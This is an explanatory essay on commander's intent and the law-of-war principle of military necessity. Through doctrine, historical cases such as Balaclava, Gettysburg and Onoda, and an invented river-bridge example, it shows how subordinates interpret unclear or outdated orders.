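# Commander's intent and military necessity when orders are unclear or out of date

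## Commander's intent and military necessity: what each one asks

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and its end state, the conditions the commander wants to exist when it is over. Commanders write it so that subordinates can decide what to do when the plan fails. Military necessity is a principle of the law of war, the international law that governs how armed forces fight. It permits measures needed to defeat the enemy, provided the law of war does not prohibit them.

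Commander's intent and military necessity developed separately, the first among soldiers thinking about command and the second among lawyers, but both apply when a subordinate's order is ambiguous or out of date. The subordinate has to work out what the commander would want now, and whether the law allows the force this would take. The same two questions arise for an automated system that acts on human orders.

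### Intent and the orders built around it

The standard American text on intent is the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), which soldiers usually cite as ADP 6-0. *Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles* (Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern, 2026) still treats it as the publication that codifies the Army's approach. *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019) presented the edition as a response to lessons learned since 2012. One lesson was that the Army had been using "mission command" for a philosophy, a staff function and a system all at once, so leaders had different ideas of what it required of them. Since 2019 the Army has used the term only for an approach to command that sets the result and leaves the method to subordinates.

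Intent makes that approach workable. The U.S. Army takes its definition from joint doctrine, which the American services share. An intent statement gives the purpose of the operation and the desired end state clearly and briefly enough that subordinate commanders can pursue the result without further orders, even when events do not follow the plan. Anything longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long. The commander should write it personally and, where possible, deliver it face to face, so that people can ask on the spot what a phrase means. Soldiers two echelons down (levels of command, such as company, battalion or brigade) should be able to remember it without the written order. Each commander's intent must also fit within the intent of the commander two levels up.

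The Army lets commanders choose the format of their intent statement, which may contain a purpose, key tasks and an end state. The purpose relates the unit's operation to what the higher commander is trying to do, so it is broader than the reason given in a mission statement for the unit's own task. The end state can describe where the friendly force should be relative to the enemy, the terrain and the civilian population.

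Key tasks are easier to misunderstand. They are what the force as a whole must do to reach the end state, and no single unit should read them as its own assignment, although a unit may infer work for itself from them. They are most useful when the plan no longer fits the situation, because subordinates can check an improvised action against them. The Army has commanders attach a purpose to each key task for the same reason.

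A mission order stresses the results a subordinate should attain and leaves out how to attain them. It is a way of writing the Army's usual five-paragraph order, not a separate type of document. It still tells each unit who, what, when, where and why, with most of the emphasis on why. The amount of detail needed varies even within a single operation. For example, landing troops by helicopter takes precise coordination, while their manoeuvre on the ground afterwards needs much less.

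Disciplined initiative is the duty to act within the commander's intent when orders no longer fit the situation. Subordinates follow their orders until they realise that the orders and the plan no longer fit, then act to achieve the intent and report when they can. The Army describes this as a requirement rather than just a permission, though its test for departing from an order also weighs urgency and the risk to the wider operation. The commander's intent therefore gives subordinates grounds to act without new instructions and limits what they may do on that basis.

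The British Field Marshal William Slim, who fought the Japanese in Burma in the Second World War, recalled that dozens of operation orders went out in his name but that he wrote only the paragraph on his intention. He called that paragraph "the one overriding expression of will" and thought it should dominate everything else in the order and every action in the army. Much of the American definition concerns what happens when the plan breaks down, while on Slim's account the intention governs how everyone reads the order from the start. The difference is mostly one of emphasis, since American commanders also plan from the intent, but Slim's version is more useful for an order that was unclear when it was issued.

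### Where the idea came from

The U.S. Army traces this way of commanding to Prussia. After Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena in 1806 (the Army's text misdates the battle to 1809), reformers such as Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau set about rebuilding it. Decades of debate rested on the observation that officers in the field often knew more about the battle than the general staff did, and could respond better if they had the authority to decide. That is still the main argument for commanding this way.

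Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, turned the observation into a method. He held that no plan extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. Each large engagement creates a new situation that calls for new decisions. So a commander should issue only the most essential orders, name the objective and leave the tactical detail to subordinates. Moltke thought a commander who kept intervening would take over his subordinates' work and end up with more than he could do. This method became known as *Auftragstaktik*, literally "mission tactics", and entered the German drill regulations in 1888, after the wars of 1864, 1866 and 1870. As the Army describes it, the method required leaders to adapt to what they saw for themselves, even if their decisions violated earlier directives.

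American officers had been doing something similar without the vocabulary. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant wrote to William Sherman that he would not lay down a plan of campaign, only "the work it is desirable to have done". Sherman was to break up the Confederate army under Joseph Johnston and damage the enemy's war resources in his own way, and to send Grant his plan as early as he could. Sherman replied within days with his plan and restated the purpose in his own words, saying he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. The Army now holds up the exchange as a model of clear intent, though that label is retrospective. The letters show the subordinate proving that he has understood, a part of the process that a definition leaves out.

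The Army's Field Service Regulations of 1905 connected the principle to stale orders. An order should contain everything beyond the subordinate's independent authority, "but nothing more". The writer should avoid detailed instructions if the order would take a long time to arrive and the situation might change on the way, or if the writer could not completely foresee the circumstances. The order should instead stress the object and leave the means open. By 1941 the Army was instructing commanders to judge their own decisions by whether they furthered the higher commander's intentions.

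The formal vocabulary came much later. According to Berntsen and colleagues, the elements of mission command were scattered across American publications for decades, under names such as "mission type tactics", and began to be combined in 1993. That year's edition of FM 100-5, the Army's operations manual, defined commander's intent as a concise expression of the larger aim and the desired end state. It required every soldier to know the intent of the commanders two levels up, so that people could keep working towards a common goal if communications failed. The term "mission command" entered Army doctrine in 2003.

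Research by Berntsen and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that a good radio link removes the need for a good intent statement, even though a company in doubt could call and ask. They looked at American forces between 1989 and 1993, when satellite navigation, night-vision equipment, frequency-hopping radios and airborne surveillance were changing how troops worked. They scored doctrines, technologies and operations as −1, 0 or +1 and added up the results. Equipment in the hands of small units mostly supported decentralised command. Networks that served higher headquarters tended to erode trust between levels, because senior commanders could see more of the battlefield but understand it differently from the people on it. The scores are suggestive at best, because they rest on the three researchers' own coding of selected events.

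### Military necessity and the law around it

The classic definition of military necessity, like Grant's letter, dates from the American Civil War. It appears in the Lieber Code of 1863, which regulated the conduct of Union soldiers and was one of the first national codifications of its kind, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. Article 14 limits military necessity to measures that are "indispensable for securing the ends of the war" and "lawful according to the modern law and usages of war".

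A measure has to meet both conditions. Killing prisoners might free their guards for the front, but it is still a crime. Necessity also gives no reason for a legal act that does nothing towards winning. Article 16 adds that necessity never covers cruelty, which the Code defines as inflicting suffering for its own sake or for revenge.

The US Department of Defense's current definition keeps the same structure. Its *Law of War Manual* (2015, updated 2023) defines military necessity as the principle that justifies all measures needed to defeat the enemy "as quickly and efficiently as possible", so long as the law of war does not prohibit them. The July 2023 text is the manual's third update, according to the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023). The manual gives American forces authoritative guidance, but it represents the Department's views,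 not an international consensus.

The wording of military necessity has changed over the years. Lieber's "indispensable" is on its face stricter than the Department's "needed", and because the Department mentions speed and efficiency, a measure can qualify by shortening the fighting. Under the British manual of 2004 and NATO's glossary, necessity covers what is required for the successful conclusion of a military operation. An operation is narrower than the defeat of the enemy, and it is what an intent statement describes, so the NATO wording brings military necessity closer to commander's intent. This is a weak basis for argument, however, because the British manual then restates its definition in terms of the enemy's complete or partial submission.

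All these texts treat necessity as a principle, which is less specific than a rule. Under the American *Law of War Manual*, practitioners use it to interpret specific rules and as a general guide where no specific rule applies. It can justify killing enemy soldiers and destroying property, as well as capture, intelligence-gathering or propaganda. Lawyers disagree about how far it also restrains force that no specific rule forbids.

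Proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), rules of engagement are official directives on when, where, how and against whom forces may use force, and they must always comply with the law of war.

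### The bridge

An invented example can show how intent and necessity bear on one decision. A beaten enemy force is retreating north along a road on the east bank of a river. A brigade on the west bank wants to cross, reach a road junction before the enemy does and block its way. The nearest bridge that can carry the brigade's vehicles has a village at its eastern end, and people still live there. At 22:00 the battalion commander sends an order to B Company, the unit closest to the bridge, and includes the intent of the brigade commander, two levels above the company.

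The order reads:

> B Company secures the road bridge by 06:00 so that the brigade can cross the river and cut off the retreating enemy.

The brigade commander's intent reads:

> The purpose is to stop the enemy force on the east bank from escaping north and joining the defences there. The key tasks are to get the brigade across the river before the enemy passes the road junction, block the road there so that the enemy has no way out, and keep a crossing open behind us for fuel and ambulances. In the end state, the enemy force has no route north and can no longer fight as a formation, the brigade holds the junction, the crossing carries our traffic, and the villagers are safe in their homes.

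This is a mission order. It gives a task, a time and a reason, but leaves out which way to approach the bridge, how many soldiers to put on it and what "secure" means. The key tasks belong to the brigade, so B Company has no instruction to block the junction. B Company is also helping with a river crossing and a pursuit on the same night, and the two call for different degrees of control. The U.S. Army lists river crossings among the operations that may need tight central control, because many units have to coordinate their movements, and pursuits among those that leave the most room for initiative.

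If the unit's commander thinks only about intent, she can work out that the brigade needs a usable crossing before the enemy reaches the junction, and that this matters more than the bridge itself. But she cannot work out from intent whether she may shell the houses that overlook the bridge. Clearer orders from the brigade commander about intent would not help, because a superior's wish for a result does not make every way of achieving it lawful.

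She would be just as stuck if she considered only necessity, which can help her judge whether a measure is legally justified but not whether her brigade wants it. Armies can often justify destroying a bridge under the law of war, and demolishing this one would deny it to the enemy but also wreck the brigade's plan.

Judging whether a measure is necessary depends partly on the commander's intent, because a measure has to be necessary for some purpose, and a company commander learns most of that purpose from the intent she has received. The purpose must also be legitimate. Trapping an enemy force is a legitimate military end, but punishing the village would not be, whoever signed the order. A misreading of the order therefore carries over into the legal judgement. If "secure" meant only that B Company should watch the bridge and keep enemy engineers off it, then an assault through the village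 was never needed, and the justification for destroying the houses is much weaker than the company believed when it attacked.

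## Working out what an unclear order means

B Company's commander cannot judge how much force she needs, or whether the law allows it, until she works out what "secure" means. Orders can be unclear for several reasons, each with a different remedy.

### Why orders are unclear

The most obvious cause of an unclear order is a vague word. Someone who writes "the guns" or "the front" usually has one particular thing in mind and does not notice that the phrase fits others. The reader has to find out which one the writer meant.

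Technical terms are riskier, because a reader who thinks she knows the definition sees no reason to ask. The U.S. Army's tactics manual, FM 3-90, defines "secure" as preventing the enemy from damaging or destroying a force, a facility or a place. NATO's glossary has long defined it as gaining possession of a position, with or without force, and then preventing its loss or destruction. An American company working for a British brigade could look the word up in FM 3-90 and plan the wrong operation.

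Sometimes the writer leaves out the purpose. If the battalion commander had written only "secure the bridge by 06:00", B Company could not have known whether the brigade wanted to use the bridge or to keep the enemy from using it. The purpose can be missing even from a paragraph headed "intent". In *Initiative and Intent* (1997), Ryan distinguished intent, the broad aim of an operation, from intentions, the plan for achieving it. He blamed continuing confusion in the U.S. Army on commanders and doctrine writers who had used the two words interchangeably since 1905. If a commander fills the intent paragraph with intentions, it only repeats the plan and gives subordinates little help once the plan has failed.

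An order can also contain two conflicting aims with no ranking between them. B Company's brigade commander wants to cross the river quickly and wants the villagers safe in their homes. Both aims are clear, but nobody has told the company how much of one to give up for the other.

Phrases such as "if practicable" leave a decision to the subordinate without giving the standard for making it. An officer told to take a hill if practicable does not know how many casualties would make the attack impracticable, or whether the commander would rather have the hill late than not at all.

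### Raglan's order at Balaclava

On 25 October 1854, during the Crimean War, Russian troops captured several small forts on a ridge near Balaclava, along with the British guns inside them. Lord Raglan, the British commander, was watching from high ground to the west and believed the Russians were about to drag the guns away. He ordered Lord Lucan, who commanded the cavalry in the valley below, to "advance rapidly to the front", follow the enemy and try to stop them carrying away the guns.

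Lucan could not see the captured guns from the valley floor. The guns he knew about belonged to a Russian battery at the far end of the valley, with more Russian artillery and infantry on the high ground to either side. He asked Captain Louis Nolan, who had brought the message, which guns Raglan meant. By Lucan's account, Nolan waved towards the end of the valley and said that Lucan's enemy and guns were there. Lucan passed the order on, and the Light Brigade charged the battery. About 110 of the roughly 670 men who rode died.

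"The front" and "the guns" were clear from where Raglan stood but vague to someone lower down, and he apparently did not allow for the difference. But he had included a purpose, and it counted against Lucan's reading, because the Russians were not carrying away the battery at the end of the valley. That battery was in position and ready to fire. Raglan had also sent an order earlier that morning telling the cavalry to take any opportunity to recover the heights, and he argued afterwards that Lucan should have read the two orders together. Lucan replied that the last order had left him no discretion, because it was marked "immediate" and because of the way Nolan delivered it.

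Lucan asked Nolan, the messenger, to clarify the order instead of asking the commander. Nolan died in the first minutes of the charge, so nobody could establish what he had meant by his gesture.

### Lee's order to Ewell at Gettysburg

On the afternoon of 1 July 1863, Confederate troops drove a Union force through Gettysburg and onto Cemetery Hill, just to the south. Robert E. Lee, the Confederate commander, wanted the hill. He later reported that he had instructed Richard Ewell, one of his corps commanders, to take it "if he found it practicable", but to avoid a general engagement until the rest of the army arrived.

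Ewell's troops were tired and disorganised after the day's fighting, and one of his three divisions was still on the road. He asked for support from the neighbouring corps but did not get it. He decided to wait for his missing division and did not attack the hill that evening. Union troops dug in overnight, and the Confederates failed to take the position over the next two days. Historians still disagree about whether Ewell could have captured the hill on the first evening.

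Lee's order combined a discretionary phrase with two aims he had not ranked. An assault on Cemetery Hill might have started the general engagement that Ewell was supposed to avoid, and Ewell could not tell from the wording which risk Lee would rather run. What Ewell heard is also uncertain. Walter Taylor, the staff officer who carried the message, later remembered Lee saying that Ewell only had to press a disorganised enemy to win the heights, and that he should do so if possible. Taylor's version omitted the warning about a general engagement and would have encouraged an attack much more strongly than Lee's.

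A common explanation is that Lee was used to writing this way to Stonewall Jackson, and that it had worked because Jackson already knew what Lee wanted and tended to treat a suggestion from him as a reason to attack. Jackson had died in May, and Ewell had led his corps for only about a month.

### Explicit and implicit intent

In 2000, the researchers Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann distinguished explicit from implicit intent. As Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014) summarise it in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, explicit intent is what the commander puts into words: the purpose, the key tasks and the end state. Implicit intent is everything the commander means but leaves out, such as expectations, constraints and the sort of solution the commander has in mind. Two commanders could therefore issue identical statements and want different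 things.

Subordinates learn implicit intent mostly by working with a commander, and often by making mistakes. Newcomers and units on loan from another army have had less chance to learn it. Holder (2017), in *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, reports an argument by Bryant and colleagues that people who share less implicit intent need more explicit intent to reach the same understanding. A short order that is clear to a long-standing subordinate may therefore be unclear to a new one, and the commander may not realise it.

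### How often subordinates get it right

Lawrence Shattuck, an American officer who taught at West Point, ran one of the few direct tests and published it in *Military Review* in 2000. Four active battalions took part: two armoured, one mechanised infantry and one cavalry squadron. Each battalion commander received a brigade order, based on a real training scenario, to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. The battalion staffs had a week to write their own orders, including an intent statement. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write theirs and brief them back to the battalion commander. The company commanders believed they were practising writing orders. Only the battalion commanders and their operations officers knew the study was about intent.

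An investigator then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In the first, the companies could not complete their own missions but could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the second, they had completed their missions easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commander's intent statement contained enough information to guide a response to both. Each battalion commander described what he expected his company commanders to do. The company commanders then said what they would do, and the battalion commander judged whether their answers matched his expectations.

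The sixteen company commanders produced 32 episodes, and the battalion commanders saw a match in 17 of them (53%). In three of the 17, the company commander had misinterpreted the available information and reached the expected decision by coincidence. In another three, the decision differed substantially from the one the battalion commander had described, but he accepted it because the company commander was thinking along the right lines. Shattuck noted that excluding those six leaves 11 matches (34%).

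The lower figure may be too strict. Under mission command, a commander should expect some subordinates to choose a different method. Removing only the three coincidences leaves 14 matches, or 44%, which is still under half.

The company commanders who matched their commander's intent began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to procedures and to the intent statement in the battalion order, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Those who failed generally did not refer to the intent statement. Some ignored information they had about the enemy, and some would not act without more. Others kept to their assigned mission after an unexpected event nearby put the larger operation at risk. In a few cases the company and battalion commanders defined a standard term, such as "delay", differently.

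The company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and Shattuck found no sign that longer relationships produced better matches. This is some evidence against the idea that people absorb implicit intent over time, although a study of sixteen people could easily miss a moderate effect.

The percentages are also imprecise. Even if all 32 episodes were independent, a standard 95% interval around the 53% would run from about 36% to 69%. They were not independent, because each company commander supplied two and each battalion commander judged eight. Shattuck also chose situations in which the original plan no longer told the companies what to do, so the results do not measure how often officers misunderstand orders in general. The battalions were American units of the 1990s on an exercise in garrison. The study is better evidence that capable officers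 can misread a usable intent statement after two weeks of preparation than for any particular failure rate.

Some intent statements are unclear because of how they are written. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 of them and found that they ran from 21 to 484 words, with most between 76 and 200. Many did not follow the Army's guidance on content and structure. Shattuck describes a brigade commander who prided himself on his clear intent statements but had filled most of one with instructions to individual units. When a battalion commander asked him to clarify a mission, he replied in some frustration that another task force would not get through unless the battalion did its job properly. Shattuck thought this reply was arguably a clearer statement of intent than the written one.

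Holder describes a 2007 experiment in which Winner and colleagues compared two kinds of intent statement. One prescribed particular courses of action, and the other gave priorities, such as risk and cost, for choosing between them. Subordinates who received the priorities interpreted the intent more consistently and adapted better. Holder also cites Murphy, who found in 2002 that American and Australian soldiers prioritized different parts of an intent statement, and that understanding varied with the complexity of the scenario.

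Army trainers still complain about unclear orders. In Army Times' *Headed to a combat training center* (2022), Captain David Conser, who worked at the Army's training centre in Germany, said leaders at every level "do not clearly articulate the commander's intent or concept of operation". This is his impression, but he had watched many units on exercise.

### A procedure for reading the order

A subordinate with an unclear order should start with the purpose of the commanders one and two levels up. Ryan describes this as the normal way for commanders to work out their own mission. For each possible reading of the order, the subordinate can ask whether carrying it out perfectly would bring the higher commanders closer to their end state. If it wouldn't, that reading is probably wrong, even if it fits the order's wording.

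More than one reading may fit the commander's intent. The subordinate should then check the concept of operations, the part of the order in which the commander describes how the different units will work together. Ryan describes it as concerned with method, so it tells her more than the intent does about who is supposed to do what. She should doubt any reading that would have two companies doing the same job or leave an essential job to nobody. She should also look at earlier orders in the same series, as Raglan expected Lucan to do.

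An officer who receives an unclear order can talk to the commanders of neighbouring units, who may have received the same order and heard an explanation that she missed. They also need to know what she is planning. Shattuck recalls Israel's 1956 campaign in Sinai, in which Moshe Dayan gave his brigade commanders distant objectives and great independence. Once, a brigade watched while two others fought to capture an objective. Talking to neighbours can prevent that sort of failure, but neighbours who agree with her reading of the order may have made the same mistake about what the commander meant.

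The most useful check is for the subordinate to brief the plan back to the commander, explaining in her own words what she intends to do and why, much as Sherman did in his reply to Grant. This can expose a misunderstanding that neither of them knew about, which a direct question cannot do, because people only ask about what they already find unclear.

Busy headquarters sometimes skip this step without noticing. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *FY 24 Mission Command Training Program Key Observations* (2025) drew on four large American exercises in which senior commanders met regularly to discuss the situation, usually without most of their staff. Participants often treated the guidance from these meetings as an approved back-brief. The trainers warned that this omitted a critical check on whether the plan still met the commander's intent. They also found that the planning team might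 work from the new guidance while the rest of the staff continued with the old.

A back-brief shows whether a subordinate's plan is acceptable, but not what she will do if the plan fails. In Shattuck's study, all the company commanders had briefed their orders to the battalion commander, but many still misjudged what he would want when the situation changed. Back-briefs work better if the commander adds "what if" questions. Shattuck suggested filming commanders and subordinates separately as they reasoned aloud through several situation reports, then having them compare the recordings.

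Orvis and colleagues developed a simpler version for company commanders, a folding pocket card. The commander invents a scenario, changes one thing about it, asks subordinates what they would do and then discusses their reasons. In tests with 166 soldiers in 49 teams, shared interpretation of intent increased after two hours of use. While designing the card, the researchers noticed that many commanders asked one "what if" after another without discussing why an answer did or did not fit their intent. The reasons matter because a subordinate can give the right answer by luck, as three of Shattuck's company commanders did.

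If the order is still unclear, the subordinate should ask someone who knows the answer and name the readings she is choosing between. "Do you want the whole village cleared, or only the bridge held?" is easier to answer over a bad radio link than "What do you mean by secure?" How long she can wait for a reply depends on the consequences of delay, which she also weighs later when deciding whether to comply, ask or depart from the order.

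If the subordinate gets no answer and two or more lawful readings remain, she should prefer the one she can undo if it turns out to be wrong. She will probably learn more as the operation goes on, and a reversible choice lets her use what she learns. One objection is that this rule will make subordinates timid, when mission command depends on their willingness to act. But she uses it only when purpose, plan and consultation have not settled the choice, and she still acts on the reading she picks.

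The cautious choice can be irreversible. Ewell could have called off an attack on Cemetery Hill after taking some losses, but he could not recover the hours Union troops spent fortifying it. A subordinate comparing two readings of an order has to consider both the damage she might do by acting and the opportunities she will lose by waiting.

### What "secure" means at the bridge

B Company's commander could read the order in three ways. It could mean holding the bridge, which requires taking both ends and keeping the enemy from damaging or retaking it. It could mean clearing the area, which would also require searching the village to remove every enemy soldier. Or it could mean destroying the bridge so that the enemy can never use it.

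The purpose rules out destroying it, because the brigade has to cross and then keep a crossing open behind it.

It is harder to choose between holding and clearing, because the brigade could cross after either. The choice depends on whether enemy soldiers in the village could stop the crossing. Holding the two ends of the bridge will not be enough if they are in houses overlooking it. If they are on the far side of the village and cannot see the bridge, clearing every street would endanger the villagers and take time the company may not have before 06:00. The purpose therefore favours holding the bridge and any ground the enemy would need to fire on it or blow it up.

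The battalion's concept of operations should show whether another unit is responsible for dealing with the village. If so, a full clearance by B Company could put two friendly units in the same streets in the dark. Otherwise, B Company probably has to handle any threat from there itself. She should also speak to the engineers who will check the bridge for explosives and to the commander of the first unit due to cross, who can tell her how much space the vehicles need at the eastern end.

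She then briefs the battalion commander on her plan. She will put soldiers at both ends of the bridge, control the houses that overlook it and leave the rest of the village alone unless the enemy fires from there. She also asks whether she should delay the crossing or fight through if enemy soldiers are still in those houses at 05:30. From the answer she will learn how the battalion commander ranks the deadline against the danger to the villagers, which she can't learn from the written order.

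If she cannot reach the battalion commander, she should plan to hold. A company holding the bridge can still move into the village if later told to, but it cannot undo the damage from a night of fighting between the houses. The time to make that move will run out as 06:00 approaches, so she should post soldiers early to watch the overlooking houses and keep enough in reserve to clear those houses before the first vehicles arrive.

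## Recognising that an order or its purpose is out of date

B Company's commander has decided how to read "secure", but the order was sent at 22:00 and the facts can change before 06:00. If they do, whether she can still rely on the order depends on which part of it no longer fits the facts.

### The task, the plan and the purpose

An order can become outdated when the assigned task no longer serves its purpose, even if the purpose still holds. If a flood carried the bridge away at midnight, B Company could still occupy both banks by 06:00, but nobody would get across. The brigade would still want to cut off the enemy, but occupying the banks would no longer help.

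The plan can also stop fitting the situation while the task stays useful. Suppose the company planned to rush the eastern end of the bridge because it expected ten defenders, and it finds a hundred. The brigade still needs the bridge, so the company needs a different way to take it. Its commander can usually change the method without changing the order. This is harder if the failed plan belongs to a higher headquarters and other units are still following it.

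Finally, the purpose can lapse, which is called outdated intent. If the enemy column has already driven north past the road junction, capturing the bridge can no longer cut it off as the brigade commander wanted. Intent is also outdated when the force could still achieve the purpose but the commander no longer wants it, for example because the two governments have agreed a ceasefire.

### Why outdated intent is the hardest to recognise

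A commander's intent is meant to outlast the plan, so a subordinate whose task or plan has failed can test any new idea against the purpose it states. She cannot do this when the purpose itself is in doubt. The commander also wrote the intent at about the same time as the plan and from the same reports, so whatever invalidated the plan may also have invalidated the purpose.

Training adds to the problem because soldiers learn to expect lost contact and broken plans, and to keep working towards the intent despite them. But a unit would experience much the same things if its commander had abandoned the operation and could not get word to it.

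The evidence is also further away. B Company will see for itself that a bridge has collapsed, but the brigade's reconnaissance will probably learn the enemy column's position at the junction before the company does.

The experiment with four American battalions tested only the easier case, in which the battalion commander's intent stayed valid in both situation reports. Company commanders might do worse when they also have to judge whether the intent still holds, but the experiment did not measure this.

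If the brigade's purpose has lapsed, a subordinate can sometimes rely on what the division wanted the brigade to achieve, provided someone has told her what that was and it still holds. Higher purposes are broader, so they last longer but give less guidance. "Win the war", for example, stays valid until the war ends but is too general to help her decide what to do about a bridge.

### Tracking the assumptions

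Every order rests on assumptions the commander made when issuing it. In the early 1990s James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a planning method for the U.S. Army that starts from such assumptions. Planners look for those that are "load-bearing", meaning the plan would have to change if they failed, and also vulnerable, meaning they could plausibly fail while the plan is in use. For each one they name a signpost, an event that would show the assumption was failing. Dewar's team designed the method for long-range planning, but a company commander can do a rough version in a few minutes.

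| Assumption behind the order | Sign that it has failed | Who would probably see it first | What would be out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge can carry the brigade's vehicles | Engineers find a cracked support | B Company | The task |
| Few enemy soldiers hold the eastern end | Heavy fire from several houses at once | B Company | The company's plan |
| The brigade will cross here | Bridging equipment goes to another site | The first unit due to cross | Possibly the task |
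| The enemy has not passed the junction | Scouts see the column north of it | Brigade reconnaissance | The purpose |

A sign has to be something a tired soldier could see and report. "Enemy resistance is weakening" is too vague, because two people could watch the same fight and disagree about it. An event that doesn't happen can also be a sign, if someone has set a time for it. For example, if no engineers have come to check the bridge by 04:30, the company should wonder whether anyone still means to use it.

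The subordinate should then work out when the commander last had accurate information about the situation, which may be older than the order itself. If the battalion commander wrote at 22:00 but relied on a patrol that left the village at 18:00, his information about the village was already four hours old. The U.S. Army calls shared understanding "perishable" and expects commanders and subordinates to keep talking to maintain it. If they have not spoken since the order went out, she should assume that they no longer understand the situation in the same way.

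She also has to ask whether the commander knows what she knows. If he knew about a difficulty when he issued the order, it is no evidence that the order is out of date. The brigade commander, for instance, knew that people were living in the village, because he mentioned them in his intent. A fact he does not know, and which would probably have changed his decision, is much stronger evidence.

However, the commander may know things that she does not. An order to hold a bridge that seems useless could make sense if a second brigade will need it at noon. If an order surprises her, she should therefore check it before concluding that it is wrong.

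### What planners can build in

Subordinates have less to guess if planners decide in advance which changes would matter, and American planners use several linked tools to do this. A decision point is a time or place at which the commander expects to make a particular choice. The commander's critical information requirements are the few facts about the enemy and the commander's own force needed to make that choice. A branch plan sets out what the force will do if the commander chooses the alternative.

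In the bridge example, the brigade staff might plan a branch in which the brigade crosses on a floating bridge a few kilometres to the south. The decision point would be 03:00, because the engineers need three hours to build the floating bridge. The critical information would be whether the road bridge is intact and how strongly the enemy holds it. B Company would then know that crossing in the south was one of the brigade's own options, and that its report on the road bridge had to arrive before 03:00, since even a better report at 04:00 would be too late to affect the decision.

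Staffs often keep branch plans at headquarters to save time or protect a secret. This is a mistake if a company could later take the branch for a collapse of the plan. One sentence in the order, such as "the brigade may cross to the south instead", would be enough to prevent this, though an enemy who captured the order could read it too.

Planners can also put a time limit on the order. A commander might write that the company should hold the bridge until noon and then rejoin the battalion unless it hears otherwise. This stops a forgotten unit from carrying on indefinitely, but it also lets the enemy end the task at noon by jamming any order to stay. An order with no time limit stays in force even if everyone who could cancel it is dead or out of reach. The planner has to decide whether it would be worse for the unit to stop too early or to never stop.

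### False reports and enemy deception

A subordinate who looks hard for signs of failure will sometimes find false ones. On 20 May 1941 German paratroopers attacked the airfield at Maleme in Crete, which a New Zealand battalion under Lieutenant Colonel Leslie Andrew was defending. Andrew lost contact with his forward companies and came to believe the Germans had overrun them. His brigade commander left the decision to him, and he withdrew that night from the hill that dominated the airfield. Some of those forward companies were still in position. The next day the Germans landed reinforcements on the airfield, and within two weeks they held the island.

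Andrew's purpose, to deny the Germans the airfield, was as valid at midnight as it had been that morning. He had treated silence from his companies as evidence that they had been destroyed, but damaged radios and cut telephone lines would have had the same effect. His superior's consent did not correct the mistake, because the superior knew even less about the forward companies than he did. Sending a night patrol to find them would have been dangerous, but a much better test of whether they had survived.

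The enemy can also fake evidence that an order is out of date. From October 1943, the Royal Air Force had German speakers in England give false directions to German night-fighter pilots over the pilots' own radio frequencies during British bombing raids. The deception worked partly because real controllers redirected pilots constantly, so another change of instructions was not unusual.

A subordinate can therefore ask how likely she would be to see a given sign if the order were still valid. Confusion on the radio is common in any battle, so it is weak evidence that the order is out of date. She should also ask whether reports have separate sources, since three neighbouring units that all say the brigade has withdrawn may have heard it from the same driver.

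### Hiroo Onoda

Hiroo Onoda was a Japanese intelligence officer who kept fighting in the Philippines for 29 years after Japan surrendered. He reached the island of Lubang in December 1944. According to the Philippine Daily Inquirer's *Hiroo Onoda* (2014), his task was to destroy the pier and the airfield to hamper an enemy landing, but higher-ranking officers on the island obstructed him. Once American troops landed in February 1945, the task no longer served its purpose.

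Onoda still had his wider instructions, which Mike Dash History's *Final straggler* (2015) describes as orders to withdraw into the interior and harass the occupying forces until the Japanese army came back. His superiors forbade him to take his own life and told him that it "may take three years, it may take five", but that the army would return for him whatever happened. Langbart's *Onoda of the Jungle* (2023) records that he was also never to surrender. The Japan Times' *Hiroo Onoda* (2007) adds that he was to survive on his own until he received new orders.

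These instructions suited a guerrilla who might lose contact for years, but this also made it very hard for him to tell when they no longer applied. His superiors had warned him to expect a long silence, so he could not treat silence as a sign that anything had changed. They had not allowed for defeat, so they gave him no way to recognise it. The nearest thing to a time limit was the remark about five years, which ran out around 1950, but the promise to return "whatever happens" gave him reason to keep waiting.

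Onoda and his three companions first saw notice of the surrender in October 1945, in a message that islanders had left behind. They dismissed it because someone had recently shot at them, which they thought would not happen in peacetime. Near the end of the year, aircraft dropped leaflets with a surrender order from General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who had commanded the Japanese army in the Philippines. The men studied the leaflets and decided they were forged. According to *A Japanese Soldier Who Continued Fighting WWII*, a popular history page from Today I Found Out, the wording implied that Japan had lost, which they could not believe. In 1952 they decided that letters and photographs from their families were a trick. The Inquirer's obituary, *Japan's last WWII straggler dies at 91*, reports that there were at least four searches and that relatives appealed to Onoda over loudspeakers. He thought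 the Japanese search parties were enemy spies.

Onoda's caution about the leaflets was defensible in 1945. Leaflets are easy to forge, and an enemy who wanted guerrillas to come out of the jungle would have printed something very similar. But several weak signs can together be strong evidence. Five independent signs, each only twice as likely if the war had ended as if it was still going on, would multiply the odds that it had ended by 2⁵, or 32. Onoda attributed every sign to a single deceiver, so for him no sign supported any other. He could have looked for things a deceiver would struggle to fake, such as years without any fighting around the island. In his memoir he admitted that by 1959 he and his remaining companion, Kinshichi Kozuka, had such fixed ideas that they reinterpreted whatever did not fit.

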